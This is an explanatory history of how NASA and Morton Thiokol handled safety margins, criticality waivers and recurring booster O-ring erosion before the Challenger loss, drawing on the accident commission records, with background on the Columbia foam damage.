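# Safety margins under operating pressure in the Challenger and Columbia decisions

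## Safety factors and how a Shuttle was cleared to fly

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that carried American astronauts into orbit between 1981 and 2011. NASA, the US space agency, lost two Shuttles, each with seven people aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. That year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket whose seals had let hot gas through. Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while re-entering the atmosphere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch, 16 days earlier, and opened a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure.

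In both cases, NASA and its contractors had seen the same kind of damage on earlier flights, and the original design did not allow for it. But the vehicles kept returning safely, and the people responsible came to believe the Shuttle could tolerate the damage. Whether a safe return is evidence of spare strength depends a good deal on what engineers mean by a safety factor.

### Safety factor and margin

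Suppose engineers expect a beam to carry no more than 10 tonnes and build it to bear 30 before it breaks. The safety factor is the capacity divided by the expected load, or 30 ÷ 10 = 3. The margin is the difference between the two, 20 tonnes. Both figures assume that a 10-tonne load does not damage the beam. If the beam cracks at 10 tonnes, the engineers have misjudged either the load or the beam, and the safety factor of 3 no longer holds. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, made this point in 1986 using a bridge as his example.

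NASA has formal versions of these terms. In NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), a standard the agency first issued in 1996, the expected load is the "limit load", the greatest load a structure may meet in its service life under all expected conditions. Failure means anything that leaves a structure unable to work as designed, so a part can fail without breaking. The standard's "margin of safety" is narrower than the everyday word:

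margin of safety = allowable load ÷ (limit load × required safety factor) − 1

For the beam, with a required factor of 1.4, this gives 30 ÷ 14 − 1, or about 1.14. With a required factor of 3, it gives zero, although the beam could still carry another 20 tonnes before failing. A margin of zero still meets the requirement. The managers in the Shuttle records mostly used "margin" more loosely, to mean how far a part was from failing.

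Engineers usually explain the spare capacity as cover for unpredicted loads, for material weaker than it ought to be, and for ignorance generally. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) is stricter about what the factor covers. It lists accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending that comes with such loads, and parts slightly thinner than the stress analysis assumed. It excludes bad design, mistakes in the analysis, and holes drilled in the wrong place. Engineers account for variation in material strength separately, using statistical rules. The two accounts therefore disagree about weak material, but they are probably closer on ignorance than they look. Spare strength helps when the ignorance is about the load, as with a violent gust that nobody forecast. If the designers are wrong about how a part behaves, they may not know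 how much spare strength it has, or whether it has any.

US military aviation adopted a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for the loads on aircraft tails, and the Air Corps made it a general design requirement in 1934. According to Modlin and Zipay, nobody could justify 1.5 statistically at the time, but engineers had noticed that aircraft built to roughly that factor were flying safely. The factor of 1.4 that NASA uses for spacecraft came from a study for the booster of the X-20, an Air Force spaceplane, and its originators meant it only for that booster.

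That is a reasonable argument from past success. But the Air Corps also prohibited harmful permanent deformation at loads up to the limit load. If an aircraft had met a greater load and might have deformed, crews had to inspect it and make any necessary repairs before it flew again. NASA responded similarly to a problem on the first Shuttle flight, in 1981. The pressure wave from booster ignition had a higher frequency than engineers expected, and after the flight they found a buckled strut in the Orbiter's forward thruster system. They replaced the strut and used water to damp the wave on later launches.

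### The parts of the Shuttle

People generally use "the Space Shuttle" to mean the Orbiter, the winged craft about the size of a small airliner that carried the crew and landed on a runway. At launch it hung on the side of the External Tank, which was 154 feet long and held liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen for the Orbiter's three main engines. Two Solid Rocket Boosters, one on each side of the tank, supplied about 85 percent of the thrust.

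The boosters burned for a little over two minutes, dropped away and came down by parachute in the ocean, where NASA recovered them for reuse. Engineers could then take the joints apart and measure what had happened to the seals. The tank burned up in the atmosphere after every flight, so NASA could learn about lost foam only from marks on the Orbiter and any photographs that showed it.

The tank needed foam because it held liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at minus 423. Without insulation, the propellants would have boiled, and thick ice would have formed on the outside of the tank and could have broken off and hit the Orbiter. Machines sprayed an inch or two of foam over large areas of the tank. Workers built up thicker pieces by hand around certain fittings. These pieces included the bipod ramps, located where a two-legged strut joined the tank to the Orbiter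 near its nose.

The other thermal problem was re-entry, when the air at the Orbiter's nose and the front edges of its wings reached 2,800 to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The Orbiter's structure was thin aluminum. Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard material made from layers of graphite cloth, protected the nose and wing edges, and silica tiles, which are 90 percent air, protected most of the other hot areas. The tiles insulate so well that a person can rest a bare hand on one side while a blowtorch heats the other, but they are so fragile that a light press of a thumbnail marks some of them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the design requirements called for tiles and panels to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-cent coin after a fall of one foot. Such a low limit made sense only if nothing but tiny fragments would ever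 hit the Orbiter, and a separate requirement barred the tank from shedding debris.

### How a booster joint was meant to seal

Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the booster motors, filled steel case segments with solid propellant in Utah and sent them by rail to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Crews there stacked four segments to make each motor, connecting them at three field joints. A nozzle joint connected the case to the nozzle at the bottom.

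At a field joint, a tongue on the bottom of the upper segment, called the tang, slid into a U-shaped channel on top of the lower segment, called the clevis. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inch thick, ran around the circumference in grooves and sealed the narrow gap between the tang and the inner leg of the clevis. The primary ring was nearer the burning propellant, with the secondary ring behind it. Workers packed putty between the segments' insulation, on the propellant side of both rings.

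The seal had to form almost immediately after ignition. Gas pressure would push the putty like a piston, compressing the air between the putty and the primary ring. The compressed air would then force the ring into the gap between the tang and clevis, closing it. Engineers call this pressure actuation. If the primary ring did not seal, the pressure would reach the secondary ring and push it into the gap behind its own groove. Thiokol's analysis also predicted that the tang and clevis would bend toward each other as the pressure rose, squeezing the rings harder.

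Thiokol had based the Shuttle's booster on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a very good record. Each Titan joint had a single O-ring, and insulation that fitted tightly enough to take most of the pressure before it reached the ring. The Shuttle's joints had two O-rings with only putty in front of them, so the rings were meant to take most of the pressure themselves, with the second as a backup. The second ring also let technicians check for leaks without pressurizing the whole motor. They could pressurize the space between the rings through a small port and see whether it held.

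The putty was also meant to keep heat away from the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, let alone burn part of them away. The beam calculation works well enough for the steel cases. Before assembly, technicians pressurized each case segment to 112 percent of its maximum design operating pressure and then checked it for cracks. There was no comparable figure for the rubber O-rings because the designers had not planned for any burning.

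### From contractor to headquarters

NASA certified each Shuttle through the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that started with the companies that built the hardware and ended at headquarters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described four levels, numbered from the top down.

| Level | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, such as Morton Thiokol | Certified in writing that their own hardware was ready |
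| III | NASA project managers at the Johnson and Marshall centers; at Kennedy, the center director | Received the contractors' certificates; Kennedy checked the launch facilities |
| II | The Shuttle program manager at Johnson, in Houston | Took endorsements from every part of the program that design, manufacture and testing were up to standard |
| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, from headquarters in Washington | Chaired the final review, about two weeks before launch |

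For the boosters, the path to clearance ran from Thiokol to the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, then to Houston, then to Washington. Marshall's project managers also briefed their own center director. Starting 48 hours before launch, a Mission Management Team was responsible for the vehicle's readiness. It held a meeting called L-1 a day before liftoff to close remaining work, hear about new or continuing anomalies, and review the weather.

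Officials at the upper levels relied heavily on reports from the lower ones. Until 1983, Level III had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to Level II, along with trends and the reasons for closing each case. A revision that year limited this requirement to problems with hardware shared by several elements or with the physical connections between elements. The safety director at Johnson later said the change was meant to streamline the system for a Shuttle that NASA now considered operational.

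### Criticality, waivers and constraints

Engineers also sorted components by what would happen if they failed, always assuming the worst conditions. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed the categories:

- Criticality 1: failure of the component could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew.
- Criticality 1R: the same, but the component has a backup, and both would have to fail.
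- Criticality 2 and 2R: failure would cost the mission, without or with a backup.
- Criticality 3: everything else.

The program required subsystems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully. A Criticality 1 part could not meet that standard, so it needed a waiver, which was formal permission to fly without meeting the requirement. It also went on a Critical Items List, where engineers recorded how the part might fail and why NASA should keep it anyway. The fail-safe rule did not apply to the main structure, pressure vessels or the thermal protection system. Understandably, nobody had to provide a second set of tiles or wing panels, but this meant that safety depended on the strength of the originals alone.

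A launch constraint applied to a problem rather than to a part. A 1980 Marshall letter made every open problem in categories 1, 1R, 2 or 2R a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason, such as a changed configuration, to conclude that it would not occur on the vehicle about to fly. Project offices were supposed to tell Level II about any constraint.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, gave the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident a different account of the practice. He said a constraint meant presenting the latest observations at the Flight Readiness Review and showing that they lay within the program's "experience base" and that the earlier tests and analysis still held. He also had authority to waive the constraint for his own boosters. A problem that everyone expects to recur can pass Mulloy's test, but it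 is hard to see how it could pass the one in the letter.

### NASA's labels for known problems

After a flight, NASA could record an unexpected event as an In-Flight Anomaly. A named part of the organization then had to resolve the problem before the next launch, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Officials called this "closing" the anomaly. Much of the argument over whether to fly again was about which of four labels to apply. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced the definitions of these labels.

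"In family" meant a reportable problem that was "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood." Performance outside the permitted limits could also be called "in family" if it had happened before and the Shuttle program or the design project specifically approved the label. "Out of family" meant performance outside the expected range, or something that had not happened before.

"Accepted risk" applied to a threat that NASA knew and understood but could not completely remove. The circumstances behind the threat had to be unlikely to recur, and the definition therefore called it "a tolerable threat to the conduct of a Shuttle mission." Read literally, this would exclude a fault that recurred every few flights. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that NASA understood the circumstance and that it posed no threat to crew or vehicle.

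The last two labels cannot both be right about the same event, because one means that it poses a threat and the other means that it does not. In 1992, however, two NASA offices each applied a different one of these labels to the same loss of foam.

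## 1977–1984: booster seal damage is given an acceptable limit

In September 1977, three and a half years before the first Shuttle flight, Thiokol tested the strength of a steel booster case by filling it with water and raising the pressure to about 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi), one and a half times the pressure inside a burning motor. The steel passed, but instruments that engineers had attached to one joint's leak-check port showed that the tang and the inner leg of the clevis were bending apart, although Thiokol had predicted they would bend together. Arnold Thompson, a structures supervisor at Thiokol, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the joint had opened by as much as 0.052 inch at the primary ring.

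*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center that is less critical of its managers than the Commission was, attributes the bending to the joint being thicker and stiffer than the case walls on either side of it. Under pressure, the walls swelled outward and spread the tang and clevis apart, which engineers called joint rotation.

A few hundredths of an inch mattered because the rings were squeezed so little to begin with. Mulloy told the Commission in 1986 that the minimum squeeze in the flight joints was about 0.020 inch. If the metal moves away by more than that, the ring loses contact unless the rubber springs back or gas pressure pushes it into the gap.

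### Thiokol and Marshall read the same test differently

Both O-rings leaked in the 1977 test, and engineers found pinches and cuts in the rubber when they took the joint apart. Thiokol thought the test had been unusually hard on the rings. According to *Power to Explore*, the company had put the same joint and rings through 20 pressure cycles, and the rings leaked only in the last few. Its engineers believed that each cycle had pushed the rubber farther into the gap until it failed. Thiokol proposed to prevent leaks in flight by assembling the joints carefully and using shims, U-shaped metal clips that fitted between the tang and the outer leg of the clevis and kept the rings compressed.

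This was a fair point about the leak, since the rings in a real motor have to hold for only one firing, but the joint still did not close under pressure.

In October 1977, Marshall engineer Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and that the best long-term fix was to redesign the tang. He then drafted two memos to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. Ray's superior John Miller, chief of the solid rocket motor branch, signed and sent them. In the first, from January 1978, Ray and Miller warned that without shims to keep the rings squeezed, hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophic failure.

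More tests followed that summer, this time with oil as the pressurizing fluid. The joints again opened more than Thiokol expected, and some oil got past the rings. Thiokol's engineers answered that the test pressure was higher than flight pressure and that very little oil had escaped, and they again blamed the repeated cycles. Ray and Miller called the company's position "completely unacceptable" in their second memo, in January 1979. They argued that the gap was so large that the primary ring could seal only if pressure forced it into the opening, which went against industry and government practice. They added that the secondary ring could come away from the tang altogether, and that Thiokol's contract required seals whose performance could be verified, whereas tests had shown the secondary ring to be unsatisfactory.

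Ray also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers in February 1979. People at Precision Rubber Products told him the gap was larger than anything in their experience. People at Parker Seal, which supplied the booster's rings, were surprised that the seal had worked so well. Ray noted a suggestion that NASA consider a different type of seal.

The Commission found no reply from Eudy to Miller, and no record that Thiokol heard about the visits. Marshall's managers kept the design, largely because of the static firings, in which Thiokol bolted down a complete motor and burned it on the ground. By early 1980, Thiokol had fired seven motors this way without a leak from a case joint. William Lucas, Marshall's director, later said that the center did not consider itself expert in solid rockets and relied on Thiokol.

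The seven successful firings tested joints that were not in flight condition. *Power to Explore* reports that after assembling a test motor, engineers crawled through the hollow center of the propellant and packed extra putty into any gaps, which nobody did to a motor on the launch pad. The firings therefore showed little about what would happen when the putty had a hole in it, which turned out to be how most of the damage began.

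Ray and Miller wanted a redesigned joint on hardware for later missions, but they did not ask NASA to keep the Shuttle on the ground. When they failed to get the redesign, they pressed for tighter assembly requirements.

### The joint loses its backup on paper

In 1980 NASA convened a committee to judge whether the Shuttle was ready to fly. Its propulsion members asked for motor firings at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and for a burst test with one O-ring removed. The committee accepted NASA's reply that existing tests were enough and that its specialists had reviewed the joint, which now had larger O-rings and thicker shims, and found the safety factors adequate.

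That November NASA rated the field joint Criticality 1R, meaning that the secondary ring would serve as a backup. But in the same entry on the Critical Items List, engineers wrote that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. By then, joint rotation could have left the secondary ring without any squeeze, and the engineers did not know whether it would seal again. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the Shuttle program, told the Commission that he would have rated a joint with that description Criticality 1.

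Marshall's management accepted Ray's view after high-pressure O-ring tests in May 1982 and tests of a new lightweight motor case. On 17 December 1982 the center changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1. The joint now officially had no backup, so it no longer met the fail-safe rule and needed a waiver.

On 1 December, Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, had written the case for keeping the joint. He cited the Titan's record, the pressure tests and the static firings as reasons to trust a single ring. But he also concluded that the secondary ring would stay in place, citing a test in which the lightweight joint moved only 0.030 inch. He was therefore arguing that the joint had two working seals in a document meant to justify flying with one. McIntosh told Commission interviewers that he had been hoping for a 1R rating.

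According to documents that the Commission collected, Mulloy's board at Marshall approved the change on 21 January 1983. Glynn Lunney, the Shuttle program manager at Johnson, approved it after a phone call with Mulloy, without calling a meeting of the board that normally controlled program requirements. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March. STS-6, the sixth Shuttle flight and the first with the lightweight case, took off a week later, on 4 April.

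Officials later disagreed about why Weeks signed when he did. Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who had worked on the waiver review at Johnson, told interviewers that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection to the flight. He said he had relied on the 1980 certification review, and that people in the program regarded the booster as one of their smallest worries.

The dates support Aldrich and Kohrs's account. STS-6 was the first flight after the joint's criticality rating changed from 1R to 1, so NASA needed either a waiver or a delay. According to the Commission's history of the reviews, Mulloy told the headquarters readiness review on 17 March, 11 days before Weeks approved the waiver, that the change was not an open item. This does not establish what Weeks was thinking, but the reason he gave is weak because the 1980 reviewers could not have considered the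 1982 tests that changed the rating.

The new rating did little to change what people believed. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle projects office, told the Commission that the joint lacked a backup only if the parts fit badly, and then only after about the first 170 milliseconds of ignition. Mulloy and his predecessor, George Hardy, agreed, and Lunney had signed the waiver with much the same understanding. None of them had written this qualification into the waiver or the Critical Items List. Ray and Miller still disputed Thiokol's measurements of how far the joint opened, and the two sides eventually agreed to settle the dispute with a "referee" test, which they had not finished when Challenger was lost.

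### The first burned ring

By the time of the waiver, hot gas had damaged a field joint in flight. After STS-2, launched on 12 November 1981, engineers took apart the right booster and found that gas had burned 0.053 inch into the primary ring of the lowest field joint, nearly a fifth of the ring's thickness. No field-joint ring on any later booster that NASA recovered had deeper erosion.

The Commission found no discussion of the damage at any level of the Flight Readiness Review for STS-3. Project officials had listed other STS-2 anomalies in those reviews and noted that they were not Criticality 1 or 2 failures. The burned joint was Criticality 1R. Marshall also did not enter the erosion in its problem assessment system, which would have given it a tracking number. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall did tell headquarters about the erosion outside the review, so it was not completely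 concealed, but nobody had to explain before STS-3 why a burned seal was safe.

Marshall's project office settled on an explanation that may have made the omission easier. Engineers had found a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil. They reasoned that heat and humidity had made the putty sticky during assembly, and planned to refrigerate it beforehand. The erosion could then be treated as a workmanship fault with a cheap remedy, so nobody had to reopen the argument about the joint.

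Reviewers were also not told that on STS-6, gas had come through the putty in both nozzle joints and heated the primary rings without eroding them. The officials preparing STS-7 did not discuss it.

### Flight 41-B and the permitted depth

The tenth Shuttle mission, called 41-B under NASA's new numbering scheme, took off on 3 February 1984. Two of its primary rings were eroded. In a field joint on the left booster, gas had burned the ring up to 0.040 inch deep over three inches. The ring in the right booster's nozzle joint had a shorter burn, 0.039 inch deep. This time Thiokol filed a problem report.

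Thiokol told Marshall that, based on recent measurements, the secondary ring would stay in place and serve as a backup. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, was not convinced. He wrote to Hardy on 29 February that Thiokol had not dealt with the effect of erosion on a ring's ability to seal, that Ray rejected its figures for joint rotation, and that its plan for solving the problem was very weak.

Within days, at a Marshall review on 8 March for the next flight, 41-C, Thiokol engineers presented a calculation that gas could burn no more than 0.090 inch into a primary ring, in either a field joint or a nozzle joint. They compared this with a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inch of rubber, mounted in a full-scale cross section of the joint, had held at 3,000 psi. A NASA chart from 1986 describes that pressure as three times the motor's maximum operating pressure. If both figures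 were right, the primary ring would still seal after the deepest possible burn.

The Commission found no earlier readiness review that mentioned "acceptable" erosion or the 0.090 figure. Later that month, Mulloy took the argument to headquarters and recommended flying 41-C while accepting that gas might reach the rings again. The Level I review agreed. *Power to Explore*, though sympathetic to the managers, concludes that Marshall had weakened its standard from no erosion to acceptable erosion.

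Someone recorded in Marshall's problem assessment system that erosion might occur on future flights, gave the two figures, and concluded that the problem was therefore not a constraint on launches. That conclusion fails the test in Marshall's 1980 letter, since the writer had conceded that the problem might well occur on the next vehicle.

The two depths were 0.005 inch apart. At a hearing in May 1986, Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, described this to Mulloy as a margin of about five and a half percent, and Mulloy agreed with the arithmetic. The factor of three on pressure was much larger, but it could not make up for an error in the predicted depth, so Thiokol had only the 0.005 inch to cover one.

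### What the calculation left out

At ignition, hot gas rushes through a hole in the putty into the small space in front of the primary ring and strikes the rubber as a narrow jet. Once the space has filled and the pressure is the same on both sides of the putty, the gas stops flowing and the burning stops. Thiokol's engineers could therefore estimate the deepest possible burn from the size of the space and the time it took to fill. They later concluded that a smaller hole and a larger space made the damage worse.

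The calculation assumes that the ring has already sealed. If it has not, gas also flows past it into the space between the two rings, burning the edge of the ring. This flow lasts longer because there is more space to fill. Mulloy confirmed to the Commission that 0.090 inch was the maximum only for a primary ring that seals, and he was probably justified in maintaining that the calculation was correct for that case. But the reviewers of 41-C saw a chart headed "max erosion possible", although the limit applied to only one of the ways a ring could burn. In 1985 a primary ring that never sealed burned well past that limit.

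The laboratory evidence had a similar gap. Mulloy described the test behind the 0.095 figure as a cold-gas test, in which engineers simulated erosion on the ring before applying pressure. It was good evidence that a notched ring could hold a steady pressure, but it did not expose the rubber to hot gas while the ring was sealing.

The Commission found another figure, 0.125 inch, in the papers for STS-6, from early 1983. Their argument for relying on one ring included a Thiokol test in which a ring sealed at 3,000 psi with 0.125 inch cut out of it. In May 1986, however, Mulloy said the figure came from hot-gas tests in which the jet hit the ring for longer than usual and the ring still sealed. He also agreed with Keel that Thiokol obtained this result after the 0.095 inch one. Feynman objected at the hearing that he remembered engineers cutting the rubber away.

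Two sets of tests may have reached the same depth by coincidence, or Mulloy may have misremembered. The Commission printed both versions without reconciling them. If the STS-6 papers are right, Thiokol already had a result that would have left a margin of 0.035 inch in March 1984, but for some reason it relied on the one that left 0.005 inch.

### The review that 41-C did not have to wait for

George Morefield, the chief engineer of United Space Boosters, had brought up the Titan's record at the 8 March review, and he wrote to Mulloy the next day. He accepted that enough of the ring remained for it to work. But he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's, which had flown more than a thousand times without a failure. He recommended a panel to consider whether the joint needed putty at all.

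Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of how crews sealed the joints. His staff marked the order "Outside the Flight Readiness Review", which meant that 41-C could fly before Marshall had answered it. 41-C launched on 6 April 1984, the day after the order was dated. The review was due at the end of May, and Thiokol produced a plan of work that month. Thiokol and Marshall finally briefed headquarters on 19 August 1985.

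Thiokol began firing small motors into a chamber that held a section of O-ring. The engineers disagreed about how realistic these tests were. When the chamber contained no putty, the rings suffered no damage, because nothing concentrated the gas into a jet.

### How the leak check made holes in the putty

Technicians at first used a pressure of 50 psi for the leak check between the two O-rings. Putty could hold back that much pressure by itself, so a joint with a faulty primary ring might pass. The risk grew after the original supplier stopped making its putty and NASA adopted a replacement, which first flew on STS-8 in August 1983. Thiokol and Marshall raised the test pressure in stages to 200 psi, enough to blow through the putty if the primary ring leaked.

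The leak-test gas also blew through the putty when the primary ring was sound. It pushed the ring across its groove, away from the side where it had to seal at ignition, and some gas escaped past the ring as it moved. *Power to Explore* gives the usual width of the resulting gaps in the putty as about an inch. At launch, a jet of hot gas could pass through any of these gaps.

The Commission compared the test pressures with the damage on the 24 flights before Challenger's last. The counts below come from its table of flights and include rings that showed only heat marks or soot. The first nine flights include STS-4, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

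| Joint | Leak-check pressure | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 50 or 100 psi | 1 of 9 |
| Field | 200 psi | 6 of 15 |
| Nozzle | 50 psi | 1 of 8 |
| Nozzle | 100 psi | 5 of 8 |
| Nozzle | 200 psi | 7 of 8 |

The Commission wrote that the later rate for field joints was more than half, but its own table supports a lower figure. It gave rates of 12, 56 and 88 percent for the nozzle joints, and the middle figure would fit five flights in nine better than five in eight. The rise is large whichever figures are used.

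It is harder to say whether the pressure caused all of it. When Keel read him the nozzle figures, Mulloy objected that nobody could draw a conclusion from a single variable, because the putty, the way crews applied it, and perhaps the roundness of the reused cases had also changed. His objection is statistically reasonable, because the new putty arrived one flight before the nozzle pressure first went up, and there were too few flights to separate the two effects.

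Statements by engineers and managers, as well as the counts, supported the case against the leak check. Miller warned Hardy in February 1984 that the check might be displacing putty and called this an urgent concern. On 9 April, Brian Russell of Thiokol reviewed the history and concluded that the putty and its application were not at fault and that the higher pressure might be increasing the chance of erosion. Mulloy agreed at the same hearing that the check was one cause of the holes and that the holes were the main cause of the erosion.

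Thiokol recommended the higher pressure anyway, and NASA accepted it. A faulty primary ring that passed inspection was worse than a sound ring with a notch in it, and Mulloy said that even Miller would not have advised returning to the lower pressure. The choice was sensible as long as the notch could never be deep enough to matter, and NASA relied on the 0.090 and 0.095 figures for that assurance.

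### From "acceptable" to "allowable"

Flight 41-C returned with erosion 0.034 inch deep in a nozzle joint and signs of heat on a field-joint ring. Thiokol described both at a lower-level review for the next flight, 41-D, but Mulloy did not mention the erosion to headquarters at the Level I review in June.

After 41-D, launched on 30 August 1984, engineers found erosion of 0.028 inch in a field joint and 0.046 inch in a nozzle joint. They also found a little soot behind the primary ring in the nozzle joint. The soot meant that gas had briefly passed a ring that Thiokol had treated as already sealed in its calculation, the first such blow-by in either kind of joint. A Marshall bulletin described the heat damage as typical of earlier flights.

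On 19 September, Mulloy told the Shuttle projects office that the maximum possible erosion was less than the "allowable" erosion. In a strength calculation, the allowable load is the load engineers have established a part can bear. Here, the allowable erosion came from a test in which a ring with some of its rubber removed still held pressure. Headquarters heard the same term a week later. The O-rings came back undamaged from the next two flights, in October and November, and Thiokol reported that to the reviewers too.

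## 1985: damage exceeds the limit and flights continue

The next flight, 51-C, lifted off on 24 January 1985 after unusually cold weather in Florida. Engineers calculated that its O-rings were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, colder than on any earlier flight. (The 5 stands for the fiscal year and the 1 for the launch site, Kennedy. The letter gives the order in which NASA scheduled the missions, which was not always the order in which they flew.)

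When engineers took the boosters apart, they found that hot gas had passed the primary ring in four joints, the nozzle joint and one field joint on each booster. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recorded the worst damage in the right booster's center field joint. Gas had burned up to 0.038 inch into the primary ring along a stretch of 12.5 inches and blackened the grease behind it over 110 degrees of the circumference. It had also heated the secondary ring but had not eroded it. This was the first flight on which gas had passed a field joint's primary ring, and the first to show heat damage to a secondary ring.

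The burn was shallower than the one on STS-2 and well within the 0.090 inch that Thiokol regarded as the maximum. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer in Thiokol's structures section, was more worried about the grease, which he described to the Commission as jet black. Chemical analysis found traces of putty and O-ring rubber in it. Gas had evidently flowed past the ring before it sealed. Such a flow burns rubber away much faster, and the 0.090-inch maximum did not account for it.

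### Eighteen pages, then one chart

On 31 January, Mulloy sent an urgent message to Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, asking for the readiness review for the next mission, 51-E, to cover every case of erosion and blow-by. If Thiokol did not have all the facts that day, Mulloy wanted to see its logic on a chart with blanks to fill in. Thiokol responded with its most detailed analysis yet, and on 12 February Mulloy and the company presented an 18-page version to Marshall's Shuttle projects office.

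Thiokol first named temperature as a factor in this round of reviews. Its engineers concluded that cold had made blow-by more likely and that 51-E could behave the same way, but that the condition was acceptable. They relied partly on the secondary ring, which they called redundant although NASA had formally stopped counting on it two years earlier. They also noted that 51-C had gone through the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which presumably made a repeat seem unlikely.

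For headquarters' final review on 21 February, Mulloy cut the 18 pages to one chart, according to the Commission's main report, or two, according to its appendix. The presentation now described the damage as an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy". It cited the review for 41-C and did not mention temperature.

The reference to 41-C was a poor fit because Mulloy had argued in that review from the deepest burn possible in a ring that seals, whereas on 51-C gas had passed two field-joint rings before they sealed. Nobody had told headquarters about the cold, so nobody there could ask what temperature was too low. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager by the time of the accident, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator who ran the final reviews, were unaware of Thiokol's concern.

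### How fast the rubber sprang back

After 51-C, Thiokol tested how well an O-ring could follow the metal as a joint opened. Engineers squeezed the rubber between two plates about as hard as a joint would. They then moved the plates apart about as fast and as far as the booster case expanded at ignition.

| Temperature | Result |
|---|---|
| 100°F | The ring stayed in contact |
| 75°F | The ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds |
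| 50°F | The ring had not regained contact after ten minutes, when engineers stopped the test |

Thiokol reported the results internally on 3 June, and Brian Russell sent them to Marshall on 9 August in reply to its questions. In the same letter, he estimated that if the primary ring failed, the secondary would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, would be less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and would have only a slight chance of sealing from 330 to 600.

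The delay at 75 degrees was four times as long as the whole period Russell was considering, so even on a warm Florida day the rubber could not spring back fast enough to keep up with the metal. The test left out gas pressure, which was supposed to push the ring into the gap, so it did not show that a primary ring would fail at 50 degrees. The result was more worrying for the secondary ring, because the pressure would reach it only after the primary had leaked, when the joint might already have opened.

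### The ring that never sealed

Mission 51-E never flew because engineers found a fault in the satellite it was to carry. Flight 51-D launched next, on 12 April, and returned with a nozzle-joint ring burned to a depth of 0.068 inch. At the 12 February review, the predicted maximum for a nozzle joint had been 0.070 inch on the primary ring and 0.004 inch on the secondary. The damage was within 0.002 inch of the primary ring's predicted maximum, but the Commission found no mention of it in any readiness review.

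Flight 51-B, launched on 29 April, used the boosters intended for 51-E, which Thiokol had given assurances about in February. Thiokol opened the left nozzle joint in Utah on 25 June, eight weeks after the launch and after another Shuttle flight, 51-G. Gas had burned 0.171 inch into the primary O-ring and 0.032 inch into the secondary. Engineers concluded that the primary ring had never sealed.

Erosion was nearly two and a half times the predicted maximum on the primary ring and eight times the predicted maximum on the secondary. The primary ring's erosion was also deeper than the 0.095 and 0.125 inch at which Thiokol had shown that a damaged ring could hold pressure. The limit justified flying only if every primary ring sealed, and this one had not, so adjusting the numbers would not have been enough.

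To justify more flights, Mulloy had to explain why other rings would seal when this one had not. He blamed the leak check. Technicians had tested that nozzle joint at 100 psi, and Thiokol's data indicated that putty could hold back that much pressure and hide a bad primary ring. Mulloy concluded that the ring had never been able to seal and that a check at 200 psi would have exposed it. When he briefed headquarters on 2 July, he presented the problem as closed. He also gave a rationale for accepting erosion of a secondary ring for the first time. The Commission noted that he did not compare the 0.171 inch of erosion with the predicted 0.070 inch in the briefing.

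Moore remembered hearing at that review that the higher pressure would "minimize or eliminate" the erosion. The Commission pointed out that NASA had already used 200 psi on four nozzle joints, on 51-D and 51-G, and that all four had eroded. Engineers had not yet opened the 51-G joints by 25 June, so Mulloy may have known only about the two on 51-D, but those were reason enough to doubt that the higher pressure would eliminate erosion.

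### A constraint on one kind of joint

In July, Mulloy and Marshall's Problem Assessment Committee made the 51-B damage a launch constraint on every flight from 51-F onward. The constraint covered the nozzle joint, and they placed no similar one on the field joint, where the backup was weaker.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy about this at the hearing on 2 May 1986. She said he had relied on the same kind of maximum-erosion analysis for both joints. She suggested that if 51-B showed the analysis failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joint was at least suspect. Mulloy first replied that a burned secondary ring was a new and more serious event and had happened only in a nozzle joint. He then gave the leak-check explanation and added that technicians were already checking field joints at 200 psi, which he said guaranteed a primary ring capable of sealing.

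He may well have been right about the 51-B ring, but his answer does not fully address Ride's question. The two field joints that let gas through on 51-C had both passed a leak check at 200 psi. The check tests whether a ring holds pressure in a motionless joint, so a ring can pass and still fail to seal while the joint is opening at ignition, particularly when the check pushes the ring the wrong way.

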